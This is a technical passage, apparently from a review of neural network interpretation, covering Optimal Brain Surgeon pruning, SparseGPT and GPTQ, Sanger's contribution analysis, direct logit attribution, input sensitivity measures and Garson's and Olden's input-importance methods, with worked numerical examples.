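Here X is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, which backpropagation supplies for every pattern. They drop the part containing t − o, because a fully trained network's outputs should be close to their targets. What remains is an average of products XXᵀ, and a standard identity updates the inverse each time one more product enters the sum:

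H⁻¹(new) = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹X)(H⁻¹X)ᵀ / (P + XᵀH⁻¹X)

The calculation starts from the identity matrix divided by a small constant α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, and needs a single pass through the data. For n weights it takes on the order of Pn² operations.

Because of this starting point, the result is the inverse of H + αI instead of H, where I is the identity matrix. H itself has no inverse when two weights are duplicates, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the error unchanged. With α = 0.0001, the formulas give each duplicate a saliency of 0.000025 and move the remaining weight to 0.99995. For the pair that cancels, they give each weight a saliency close to zero and move the other almost to zero. The method therefore finds a removable pair whose weights would look essential if each were removed alone with the rest frozen.

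The constant α also penalizes large changes to the weights, which helps keep the network where the quadratic approximation holds. Compensation increases the risk of leaving that region, because it moves the weights further from their trained values. Deleting one of the duplicates moves the weights a distance of 0.5, but deleting it and adjusting the other moves them about 0.71.

Dropping the t − o part is harder to justify late in pruning, when the errors are no longer small. Hassibi and Stork argue that keeping it would let noise in the training targets influence every deletion. They suggest imagining new targets that the network already meets. L_q then estimates half the mean squared change in the network's outputs, and, as with Li and Janson's measure, no deletion can count as an improvement.

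### Exclusive-or and the shape of the Hessian

Hassibi and Stork first tested the method on an exclusive-or network with two hidden units and nine weights, including biases. They trained it to zero error, then compared three methods of deleting one weight. Deletion by magnitude removed the output unit's bias, Optimal Brain Damage removed a weight from an input to a hidden unit, and Optimal Brain Surgeon removed that hidden unit's bias. No amount of retraining could restore zero error after either of the first two deletions, but Optimal Brain Surgeon's update to the remaining weights restored it without retraining. When they trained the network again from other starting weights, the other two methods sometimes removed a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. The paper doesn't report how many starting points they tried.

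Exclusive-or is an unusual test because it has only four patterns. A sum of four products XXᵀ can give curvature in at most four directions, and the network has nine weights. The estimated error surface is therefore flat in at least five directions, so most weights can be deleted without increasing the estimated error if the others are adjusted to compensate. The saliencies then differ mainly through α, and the method tends to select the weight it can delete with the smallest overall change to the weights. Its success here may therefore come more from keeping the weight changes small than from estimating the error accurately.

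Hassibi and Stork also report that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they investigated, with many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, considered the matrices of the handwriting network they studied diagonally dominant. The two studies used different networks and measures, and may also have coded activities differently. Coding matters, for example, when two independent hidden units, each on for half of the patterns, feed a linear output. If off and on are coded as 0 and 1, the diagonal entries for the units' outgoing weights are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.25. If they are coded as −1 and 1, the entries are 1 and 0. The diagonal assumption can therefore be poor in one network and exact in another that represents the same information.

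### Fewer weights on the MONK's problems and NETtalk

The MONK's problems are three benchmark tasks in which a network has to learn a logical rule from examples described by a few attributes. Hassibi and Stork took networks that Thrun and colleagues had trained with weight decay, and pruned them without retraining. Pruning did not change the accuracies in the table.

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
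|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Weight decay had evidently left many weights the networks didn't need. Test accuracy stayed the same, so the results don't show better generalization. The comparison also doesn't include Optimal Brain Damage.

The NETtalk experiment does show an improvement on new cases. Hassibi and Stork trained a much smaller version of the original network, with 5,546 weights. They pruned it to 2,438 weights, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560. The test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701, about 11%. Because they retrained the network between the two rounds of pruning, the gain can't be credited entirely to the choice of weights and the update formula.

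### Against Optimal Brain Damage with retraining

A year later, Hassibi and colleagues compared the two methods on the noisy classification problem described earlier, with 1,000 training patterns and 1,000 test patterns. They retrained the network after each deletion with Optimal Brain Damage, but not with Optimal Brain Surgeon.

After the first few deletions, Optimal Brain Surgeon had a lower training error than Optimal Brain Damage until it had removed 24 weights. It did badly after that, probably because the second-order approximation no longer held. Its test error fell steadily over the first 22 deletions, whereas the test error with Optimal Brain Damage moved erratically and tended to rise. When pruning started from the early-stopped network, Optimal Brain Surgeon reached its lowest test error after 17 deletions.

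Hassibi and colleagues reason that if a method has higher training error despite retraining, it must have deleted the wrong weights. That would be conclusive if each round of retraining reached a minimum, but the 60 epochs after each deletion may not have been enough. The difference in test error is even harder to interpret, because the methods differed both in which weights they deleted and in whether they retrained the network on the noisy training data. Retraining after Optimal Brain Surgeon's deletions would have helped to separate these two effects.

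They found the same pattern on a practical task, setting voltages in a photocopier from conditions such as humidity and the time since the last copy. The original network had 65 weights and a root-mean-square test error of 0.0124. With 34 weights left, the error was 0.012 after Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 after Optimal Brain Damage with retraining. Together with the first task, this is reasonable evidence that Optimal Brain Surgeon prunes small networks better than Optimal Brain Damage with retraining, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the off-diagonal terms.

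### Removing several weights in one step

Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one weight, updates the rest and computes a new inverse Hessian before the next deletion. Each step is the best single deletion under the quadratic approximation, but the resulting sequence need not be the best way to remove several weights. Suppose the output should equal x₁ + x₂, and the weights on these two inputs are both 1. A third input, nearly equal to x₁ + x₂, has a weight of 0. The method deletes the third weight first because this doesn't increase the error. If only one weight can stay, the next step has to delete the weight on x₁ or x₂, which increases the error substantially. Deleting the first two weights together and raising the third to about 1 would have increased the error almost not at all.

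Stahlberger and Riedmiller, in *Fast Network Pruning and Feature Extraction Using the Unit-OBS Algorithm*, derived the cost of deleting any set S of weights jointly, after the best adjustment of the others:

ΔE = ½ w_Sᵀ ([H⁻¹]_SS)⁻¹ w_S

Here w_S lists the weights in the set, and [H⁻¹]_SS is the block of the inverse Hessian for those weights. For a single weight the formula gives L_q, and for both duplicates it gives the correct 0.5 (apart from the tiny effect of α). Choosing which set to delete is difficult, since the MONK 1 network's 58 weights form 30,856 sets of three and about 52 billion sets of ten. Stahlberger and Riedmiller concluded that an exhaustive search was practical only up to sets of three.

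They therefore considered only sets made up of all the outgoing weights of one unit, so that each step removes a whole unit. The resulting score is a counterpart to Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, but it includes the interactions among the outgoing weights, which the first derivative omits, and allows the rest of the network to adapt.

On a medical task with 21 input measurements and three diagnostic classes, removing units first gave a smaller network than removing weights alone. Test accuracy stayed between 98.4% and 98.5%.

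| Method | Weights | Inputs used | Hidden units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 316 | 21 | 10 | – |
| Weights one at a time | 28 | 8 | 7 | 511 minutes |
| Whole units | 41 | 7 | 2 | 76 minutes |
| Whole units, then weights | 24 | 7 | 2 | 137 minutes |

The last row shows that deleting the weight with the smallest estimated effect on the error at every step doesn't always lead to the smallest network. On MONK 1, both methods ended with 14 weights and perfect accuracy, but deleting only single weights kept six inputs, while removing units first left five. Stahlberger and Riedmiller found it easier to see in the network with five inputs that the answer is yes if the first two attributes are equal or the fifth has the value 1.

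Hassibi and Stork hoped that pruning would make networks readable enough for people to recover such rules. The two MONK 1 networks support that hope. Each shows a way to do the task, but it may not be how the original 58-weight network did it, because pruning deleted some weights and changed the rest.

### From whole networks to single layers

The main obstacle to using the method on larger networks was the size of the inverse Hessian. Reed and Marks note that it has about 450,000 entries for a network of only 671 weights. Hassibi and colleagues tried keeping only the five directions in which moving the weights increased the error least, which cut the computation by a factor of ten. Pruning then stopped at 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three MONK's problems, compared with 14, 16 and 4 for the full method in the same experiment, so the discarded interactions were evidently important.

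Later researchers made the problem manageable by pruning one layer at a time. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, measure error as the squared change in a layer's outputs. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights and starts at zero, so Optimal Brain Surgeon's formulas are exact for each deletion. They also use the formulas for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, by fixing a weight at a rounded value instead of zero. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, reduced models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, process each layer's weights in a fixed order so that all its output units can share the same inverse Hessians. They deleted half the weights in the pruned layers of OPT-175B, a language model, in about four hours without retraining. Its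 perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 8.35 to 8.21, whereas deletion by magnitude raised it to about 43,000. Recent work still draws on these methods. *ROSE* (2026) changes SparseGPT's pruning order, *OBS-Diff* (2025) adapts the approach to diffusion models, which mostly generate images, and *G²PTQ* (2026) uses GPTQ for comparison. According to *CORP* (2026), the need to estimate or invert large curvature matrices still limits second-order pruning of large transformers. The formulas are also exact only for a layer's own outputs, so they don't give the effect of a deletion on the whole model's predictions.

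## Contributions: activation times outgoing weight

SparseGPT's formulas are exact because they measure error at a layer's own outputs rather than at the end of the network. Sanger's contribution, a much simpler score from 1989, is exact for a similar reason. It is the amount one unit adds to an output unit's summed input, before the squashing function, and computing it takes one multiplication.

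Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe Sanger's definition as a product of three factors. For a hidden unit j and an output unit k, on one input pattern:

cₖⱼ = wₖⱼ oⱼ sₖ

Here wₖⱼ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit and oⱼ is the hidden unit's activity. The last factor, sₖ, is 1 if the output unit should be on for this pattern and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards its target, and a negative one pushes it away.

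Sanger argued that looking at weights or activities alone could be misleading. A contribution is small if either the sending unit's activity or the weight is close to zero, even if the other is large. For example, an activity of 0.1 times a weight of 6 gives a contribution of 0.6, while 0.9 times 2 gives 1.8. If the target is 0, these contributions count as −0.6 and −1.8.

The reading network described earlier shows how activities alone can mislead. When Bullinaria grouped words by the similarity of their hidden activities, "pint" was placed with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", although the network pronounced them correctly. Multiplying the activities by the output weights and summing the results necessarily separated the two vowel sounds, because that sum, together with the bias, determines the network's output.

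### Exact before the squashing function

Without the target's sign, a contribution is one term in the output unit's net input. Cutting the connection from unit j lowers that input by exactly wₖⱼoⱼ, however large that term is. Cutting several connections into the same output unit lowers it by the sum of their terms. In a network with only one hidden layer, removing a hidden unit changes each output unit's net input by the same amount as cutting the connection between them, because the hidden unit affects the output unit only through that connection.

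The effect on the error is a different matter. Suppose two logistic output units both have a target of 1, and each receives a contribution of 2 from the same hidden unit:

| | Net input, intact | Net input, cut | Output, intact | Output, cut | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output unit | 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| Second output unit | 8 | 6 | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | 0.000003 |

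The contributions are equal, but cutting the first connection does about 77,000 times as much damage as cutting the second. The second output unit is saturated, so reducing its net input by 2 barely changes its output.

Sanger's contributions leave out the size of the error signal, which skeletonization includes. For a hidden unit j that feeds only output units, Mozer and Smolensky estimate relevance, the change in error when the unit is removed, as Σₖ δₖwₖⱼoⱼ. This multiplies each unsigned contribution wₖⱼoⱼ by the output unit's error signal δₖ. If targets are 0 or 1 and outputs never quite reach them, δₖ always has the same sign as sₖ. Summing Sanger's contributions over the output units therefore gives the skeletonization score with every error signal replaced by 1 or −1.

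That replacement discards the slope of the squashing function, which indicates saturation. With the linear error, skeletonization would estimate increases of 0.39 and 0.0007 for the two connections in the table. The true increases are 0.46 and 0.0021, so both estimates are too low, but they still clearly show that the first connection is more important.

Bullinaria's analysis of damage allows for saturation in another way, by comparing each contribution with the output unit's net input. The ratios in the table are 2 and 0.25, so only the first cut reverses the answer. Bullinaria extended this to several cuts. If single contributions exceed 1/N of the total, removing N random connections risks changing the answer. He found that, by this measure, a network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to be reasonably robust.

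Bullinaria also measured the sign of each contribution relative to the net input instead of the target. This makes no difference on patterns the network gets right. On a pattern it gets wrong, a contribution that is positive in his version supports the wrong answer and would be negative in Sanger's.

### Sanger's array for a small NETtalk

Sanger tried the method on a small version of NETtalk. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes the original design, in which a window of letters feeds a layer of hidden units, which feeds output units that represent a speech sound. Sanger arranged the contributions in a three-dimensional array, with one entry for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern.

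Such an array is too big to read directly. Bullinaria's reading network, for instance, has 300 hidden units and 76 output units, and its training words contain 12,744 letters to pronounce, so there are about 290 million contributions. Sanger therefore took two-dimensional slices and summarized each by principal component analysis. The components are a few weighted sums of the columns that account for most of the variation across the rows.

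A slice for one output unit has a column for each hidden unit and a row for each pattern. If several hidden units tend to contribute to that output on the same patterns, they appear together in a component, which suggests that they share responsibility for that output. A slice for one hidden unit has a column for each output unit and shows which outputs the hidden unit affects and on which patterns. A hidden unit may contribute a little to many outputs or a lot to a few, and a single relevance score could not distinguish these cases.

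### Connections that skip layers

Shultz and Elman wanted to analyse networks built by cascade-correlation, a method that adds hidden units during training. The network starts with only direct connections from inputs to outputs. When more units are needed, the method adds one whose activity correlates well with the remaining error, placing it in a new layer of its own. Each new unit receives connections from all the inputs and all the earlier hidden units, and every unit connects directly to the outputs.

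Analyzing only the hidden activities would miss much of what such a network does, because its direct connections from inputs to outputs do much of the computation. Shultz and Elman therefore included the contributions of every unit connected to an output, whether input or hidden. They put these contributions in a single table, with one dimension for the output connections and the other for the input patterns, so they did not need Sanger's slices.

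They trained three networks on each version of three kinds of problem:

- **Continuous exclusive-or.** The inputs were 100 points in a square divided into quadrants, and the output had to be positive in two opposite quadrants and negative in the other two. Two components of the contributions separated the points into four groups of 25, one per quadrant. No hidden unit had a clear role of its own.
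- **Arithmetic comparison.** The network had to decide whether the sum or product of two integers was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In the addition networks, one component separated "greater" from "less", with "equal" in between, and another separated "equal" from the rest. The hidden unit mainly helped to detect equality, since units that sum their inputs can already add. In the multiplication networks, hidden units also contributed to the main distinction between "greater" and "less".
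- **Two spirals.** The network had to tell apart points on two interlocking spirals, with 97 points on each. The components picked out regions that were symmetrical across the spirals, but they did not separate one spiral from the other.

The networks recruited different numbers of hidden units, but their components on a given problem were broadly similar. Shultz and Elman suggested using a unit's association with a component to predict what the network would lose without that unit, though they didn't remove any units to test this.

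In a cascade-correlation network, a contribution is still exact for the connection, but it no longer gives the effect of removing the unit, because the unit can also feed other hidden units. Suppose unit A has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2 to a linear output. It also feeds a linear unit B with a weight of 1, and B has a weight of −2 to the output. The contributions of A and B are 2 and −2. Cutting A's direct connection to the output lowers the output by 2, but removing A also reduces B's activity to 0, so the output doesn't change.

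### The target's sign

The two-spirals result made Shultz and Elman doubt the last factor in Sanger's definition, the sign of the target. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the point (−x, −y) lies on the other. If x is 3, its direct weight to the output is 0.5 and the target is positive, the contribution is 1.5. At the opposite point, x times the weight is −1.5, but the target is negative, so multiplying by its sign gives 1.5 again and removes the difference between the spirals.

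The sign can also create a distinction that the network did not make. A bias adds the same amount on every pattern, but its signed contribution changes with the correct answer. In the arithmetic networks, two output units represented "greater" as on and off, "less" as off and on, and "equal" as both on. If both biases are 1, their signed contributions are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives 2, −2 and 0, which separates "greater" from "less" and puts "equal" in between. Adding them gives 0, 0 and 2, which separates "equal" from the rest. These are the two components that Shultz and Elman found for addition, so the same components could appear in an untrained network.

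Their more general reason for leaving the sign out is that a network does not use the target when it computes its output. However, an unsigned contribution no longer shows whether a unit helps or hinders. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, reported more interesting results without the sign. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, also recommended leaving it out, but found that this alone did not separate the two spirals.

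The remaining problem was that the earlier analyses used correlations, which rescale every connection's contributions to the same spread across patterns. A weight multiplies its unit's activity by the same number for every pattern, so the rescaling cancels the weight's size. A connection whose contributions range from −0.01 to 0.01 counts as much as one whose contributions range from −5 to 5. This defeats Sanger's purpose in including the weight.

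Shultz and colleagues instead analysed covariances, which keep the contributions' original sizes. On continuous exclusive-or, the largest component now separated positive from negative outputs, and the next two followed the x and y inputs. On networks that learned both addition and multiplication, the largest component separated "greater" from "less", and the next separated the two operations. Since these contributions did not contain the target's sign, the arithmetic result is better evidence that the networks themselves made the distinction.

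On the two-spirals task, the second and fourth components together separated all but 11 points on each spiral. The largest component, with 40.7% of the variance, followed the x input. Yet the network had classified every training point correctly, so the sum of all the contributions and the bias must separate the spirals perfectly. Principal component analysis ranks components by variance, but large contributions can cancel in the sum, so the largest component need not determine the classification.

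Using covariances also changes the baseline from zero to the unit's average activity. Each contribution becomes wₖⱼ(oⱼ − average oⱼ), which is how much the net input would fall if the unit's activity on that connection were replaced with its average. A unit with constant activity therefore has no influence on the components.

### Direct logit attribution

A similar calculation for transformers is called direct logit attribution. After the last layer, the model rescales the running sum of its parts' outputs and multiplies it by a matrix of output weights. The result is a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Leaving aside constant terms, the direct contribution of part c to the logit of token t is:

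(a_c · u_t) / σ

Here a_c is the part's output, u_t is the list of output weights for the token, and σ is the number the model divides the running sum by. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. These terms, including one for the input text, add up to the logit, as Sanger's unsigned contributions and the bias add up to the net input.

Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the model's predicted probabilities, so attributing the difference between two logits is often more useful than attributing a single logit. In the task with two names, one can subtract each part's contribution to the wrong name from its contribution to the right one. If the model assigns probability only to these two names, the probability of the right one is the logistic function of the logit difference. The table above then applies unchanged. A part that adds 2 to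 the difference can decide the answer when the total difference is 1 and hardly matter when it is 8.

The attribution gives the exact effect of deleting a part's direct contribution while all later parts and σ keep their original values. Actually removing the part can change those values. In a simplified example, two parts add (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the running sum, and the model divides the sum by its length, 5. A token with output weights (0, 1) gets a logit of 0.8, all of it from the second part, so the first part's direct contribution is 0. But removing the first part reduces the length to 4, which raises the logit to 1.

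A part's effects through later parts can be much larger than its direct contribution. A head that detects a repeated name may contribute almost nothing to the logits directly, even though the heads that copy the answer depend on it. Because of self-repair, removing a part can also have no effect even though its direct contribution is large.

Calculating the contributions of units deeper inside a network requires accounting for these indirect routes. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use gradients to compute how hidden units in image-classification networks contribute to the output. They then use sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild their input from a few active features, to find groups of units that contribute together. Like Sanger, they argue that activities alone cannot show how hidden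 units drive the output. A gradient includes the routes through later layers as well as the direct one, but it no longer predicts the exact effect of removing a unit.

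## Input sensitivity and the importance of input variables

A network's output can be differentiated with respect to any unit, including an input. The derivative with respect to an input, called input sensitivity, measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. People were especially interested in inputs because, unlike hidden units, inputs have a meaning from the start. Someone who trains a network to predict fish numbers from water temperature, depth and flow will want to know which of the three matters most.

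### Sensitivity on one pattern

In a network with one hidden layer, a small rise in input xᵢ changes the net input of hidden unit j by wⱼᵢ times the rise. The squashing function multiplies this by its slope f′(netⱼ), and the outgoing weight multiplies it by wₖⱼ on the way to output unit k. Adding up the routes through all the hidden units, and multiplying by the output unit's own slope, gives the sensitivity:

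sₖᵢ = ∂oₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(netₖ) Σⱼ wₖⱼ f′(netⱼ) wⱼᵢ

For example, suppose an input feeds two logistic hidden units and the output is linear, with a slope of 1. The first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 4 and a net input of 0, where its slope is 0.25. It contributes 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2 to the sensitivity. The second has an incoming weight of 3, an outgoing weight of −4 and a net input of 6, where it is saturated and its slope is only about 0.0025. It contributes 3 × 0.0025 × (−4) = −0.03, so the total sensitivity is 1.97. Mak and Blanning (1998) divided a measure of this kind among the hidden units to interpret what each one did, and applied it to decisions about introducing new products.

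One backward pass per output unit gives that output's sensitivity to every input. The pass starts with a 1 at the output unit instead of an error signal, so the sensitivities do not depend on the target. They therefore avoid one weakness of skeletonization's score, which shrinks to zero when the output matches its target.

### Combining the patterns

Each sensitivity applies to a single pattern, so scoring an input over a whole data set requires combining many values. A plain average works poorly because an input that raises the output on half the patterns and lowers it on the other half can score zero. Researchers therefore used the mean absolute value, the root mean square or the maximum instead.

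These measures can rank inputs differently. Suppose there are 100 patterns. Input A has a sensitivity of 1 on all of them, B has 1 on half and −1 on the other half, and C has 5 on four patterns and 0 on the other 96.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The maximum is useful for deleting only inputs that never matter, although a single unusual pattern can determine its value. The root mean square gives some weight to rare cases, but not always enough. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an input with high sensitivity in only a few samples can still get a low score, which misleads the user. For example, if C had its sensitivity of 5 on one pattern instead of four, its root mean square would be 0.5.

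The paper's remedy, the α-curve, raises the absolute sensitivities to a power α, averages them and takes the α-th root. The result is the mean absolute value when α is 1 and the root mean square when α is 2, and it approaches the maximum as α grows. The curve for A stays at 1, while the curve for C climbs from 0.2 towards 5, which shows that C matters a lot in a few places.

Sensitivities also depend on units of measurement. If one network takes a length in centimetres and another takes it in metres, the first network's sensitivity to length is a hundredth of the second's, even if the two make identical predictions. The usual correction is to multiply the sensitivity by the input's range or standard deviation and divide it by the output's. Outliers can distort the range, though. If incomes run from 20,000 to 100,000 and one person earns 10 million, that income makes the range, and so the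 scaling factor, about 125 times larger.

### Deleting inputs by sensitivity

*Sensitivity Analysis for Minimization of Input Data Dimension for Feedforward Neural Network* (Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete, 1994) uses sensitivities to find inputs that a network can do without. *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* (Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada, 1995) addresses the same problem. A ranking alone does not determine how many inputs to delete. A large gap in the sorted scores can suggest a cutoff, but the scores may not have one.

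Engelbrecht (2001), in *A new pruning heuristic based on variance analysis of sensitivity information*, replaced the search for a threshold with a statistical test and applied it to hidden units as well as inputs. Under this test, a unit becomes a candidate for removal if the variance of its sensitivities across patterns does not differ significantly from zero.

A low variance in the sensitivity to an input justifies removing that input only when the average sensitivity is also small. If the output is 2x plus some function of the other inputs, the sensitivity to x is 2 on every pattern and its variance is zero, yet x may be the most important input. The variance does show curvature, and *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* takes a standard deviation well above zero as a sign that the input's relationship with the output is nonlinear.

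### A flat slope and a large effect

Even when computed exactly, an input's sensitivity does not measure the effect of removing that input. Suppose a network's output is y = tanh(5x), where tanh is a squashing function with values between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the slope is about 0.0009, so the input looks almost irrelevant, but setting x to zero changes the output from 0.9999 to 0. At x = 0 the slope is at its maximum of 5, but setting x to zero changes nothing.

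Part of the mismatch arises because a slope is a rate, whereas removal moves the input by a definite distance. Multiplying the sensitivity by the displacement from the baseline b gives a first-order estimate of how far the output will fall:

estimated fall = s × (x − b)

With a baseline of zero, the estimates compare with the true falls as follows:

| x | Slope | Estimated fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|
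| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.93 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

The displacement corrects the first row completely but does not improve the last, where the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100. It also wrongly ranks x = 0.3 below x = 0.1. A closer baseline would improve the estimate. With a baseline of 0.9, the output at x = 1 falls by 0.00016 and the estimate is 0.00009, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

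Averaging the slope over patterns can also compensate for saturation if the patterns cover the steep part of the curve. When x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the mean slope of tanh(5x) is almost exactly 1. Multiplying it by the range of 2 gives 2, the full rise of the output. Integrated gradients applies the same idea to a single case. But if x takes only the values −1 and 1, the average slope is just 0.0009, even though x alone determines the output. Such binary inputs were common in the test problems of the period, including skeletonization's cue-salience task.

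Another difference is that input sensitivity measures how the output changes, whereas the removal effect usually measures how the error changes. A network that has fitted noise through some input may be very sensitive to that input and still predict new cases better when the input is fixed at its average.

Many researchers in the 1990s also used "sensitivity" for the effects of removal, which obscured the difference between the two. Reed and Marks group skeletonization, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon under sensitivity calculations, along with a method of Karnin's that defines a weight's sensitivity as the rise in error when the weight is set to zero. Karnin estimated this rise from the training run. At every step he multiplied the slope of the error with respect to the weight by the weight's change, then added up the results and scaled the total to cover the whole distance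 from zero to the final weight. The sum includes slopes from early in training, so it can be nonzero even when the final slope is zero. But the other weights were also changing during training, so those slopes do not come from the path that a deletion would follow.

### Garson's method

David Garson's method of 1991 needs no derivatives and no data, only the weights. It divides each hidden unit's outgoing weight among the inputs in three steps:

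1. For each hidden unit, turn the absolute values of its incoming weights into shares that add up to 1.
2. Multiply each share by the absolute value of the unit's outgoing weight.
3. Add up every input's amounts over the hidden units and express them as fractions of the total.

*Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which applies the method to forecasts of radon levels in an underground laboratory, gives a different formula. The outgoing weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the same fraction, so it cancels. As a result, a hidden unit with almost no connection to the output counts as much as the unit that drives the output.

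The absolute values cause a different problem. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* describes an input that raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. The two effects should reduce the input's overall importance, but Garson's method adds them. The connection weight approach, which Julian Olden and colleagues favoured, keeps the signs and adds up the raw products:

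cᵢ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ wⱼᵢ

This is the sensitivity formula without the slopes. For tanh hidden units and a linear output, it equals the exact sensitivity when every hidden unit has a net input of zero, because the slope of tanh there is 1. As the net inputs move away from zero, the products can differ more from the actual sensitivities.

A small network shows how both methods can fail:

y = 2 tanh(3x₁ + x₂) − 2 tanh(3x₁ − x₂)

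Garson's method assigns 75% of the importance to x₁ and 25% to x₂, while the connection-weight scores are 0 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. If the hidden units were linear, the output would be 4x₂, so the connection-weight scores would be exactly right and Garson's method badly wrong. With tanh units, x₁ works as a switch, which its score of 0 does not reflect. When x₁ is 0, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 3.05, but when x₁ is 1, the same change raises it by only 0.07. The sensitivity to x₁ is −4.6 at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 but zero wherever x₁ or x₂ is zero, so even this measure depends on evaluating it at the right patterns.

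*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) concludes that measures of this kind, developed for networks with one hidden layer, are unlikely to work well in deeper ones because units can be inactive or saturated. The R function that computes connection weights still accepts any number of hidden layers, according to R Documentation's *olden {NeuralNetTools}*.

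Completely different sets of weights can also produce the same model, which is why a reply to the user rboire on a forum of the software company SAS advised against calculating importance from network weights. For example, on inputs of −1 and 1, tanh(5x) and a linear unit with a weight of 1 give practically the same outputs, but the products of their weights are 5 and 1.

### Sarle's objections

The forum reply referred to an essay by Warren Sarle, a statistician at SAS who maintained a list of frequently asked questions about neural networks. Sarle thought that explaining how to measure the importance of inputs would take too long for the list itself. He also directed readers to a bibliography on the subject and advised them, "don't believe everything you read in those papers".

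His explanation of rescaling is enough to rule out comparing raw weights. When an input's units change, as from metres to centimetres in the earlier example, the weights and biases can compensate exactly, but the input's connection weight and its share under Garson's method still change. Standardizing the inputs first removes the dependence on units, but an input's importance then depends on how much it varied in the sample, which may or may not be what the user wants.

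Correlated inputs make importance harder to measure. Sarle notes that when inputs are redundant, the training cases lie close to a smaller subspace of the possible inputs, and the network needs to be accurate only near it. The network has to extrapolate for cases away from the subspace, which rarely works well. Importance measures that change one input while holding the others fixed rely on the network's output for such cases.

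Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case, and the target is their common value. All four functions below fit the data perfectly.

| Network | Sensitivity to x₁ | Sensitivity to x₂ | Output at x₁ = x₂ = 1 after setting x₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | 10 | −9 | 10 |

Each row is correct for its own network but is not a fact about the data, where the two inputs are interchangeable. *NeuralSens* (2020), which presents software for computing sensitivities, claims that the derivatives will be the same whatever a network's structure and training conditions, as long as it predicts precisely enough. The rows contradict this claim, which is true only for directions in which the data vary. Moving both inputs together changes the output at a rate of 1 in all four networks, so a joint score for the pair would be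 stable even though the separate scores are not.

As with duplicate weights, retraining the network can make up for the loss of either input. Neither input therefore has any predictive importance, defined as how much worse prediction becomes when an input is unavailable and the network is retrained without it. This differs from the effect of removing an input from a frozen network, just as a weight's saliency differs depending on whether the other weights can adapt.

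Causal importance, by contrast, concerns what would happen in the world if somebody changed the variable. A barometer reading can predict rain very well, and a network may be very sensitive to it, but moving the needle does not change the weather. Conversely, fires need oxygen, but its level hardly varies between ordinary buildings, so measuring it does not help predict which of them will burn. Analysing the trained network alone cannot establish a variable's causal importance, because worlds with different causes could produce the same data and the same network. This matters in ecology, for instance, where someone may want to restore a river by changing the variable ranked most important.

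Sarle considers multilayer networks good at ignoring irrelevant inputs, though this requires more training data. With a limited sample, an irrelevant input will usually pick up some weight by chance, so a small positive score does not establish that the input matters. One way to address this is to compare the scores with those from networks trained on randomly shuffled data, a method that *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* takes from Olden and Jackson.

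### Tests on data with known structure

On real data, nobody knows the true importance of the inputs. A 2003 review in the journal *Ecological Modelling* compared eight methods on an ecological data set and showed that their results differed, but could not determine which method was right. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) instead simulated data with numerical relationships they had defined. They repeatedly applied the methods to these data and compared each estimated ranking of the inputs with the true one.

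The connection weight approach did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 between the estimated and true rankings, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the others identified the first few at best. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it most.

This is strong evidence against relying on Garson's method for data like those in the simulation. It is weaker evidence for connection weights in general. If an output rises or falls steadily with each input, a network can fit it with hidden units near the middle of their range, where the products of weights are close to the true slopes. A relationship that changes direction is another matter. For example, take:

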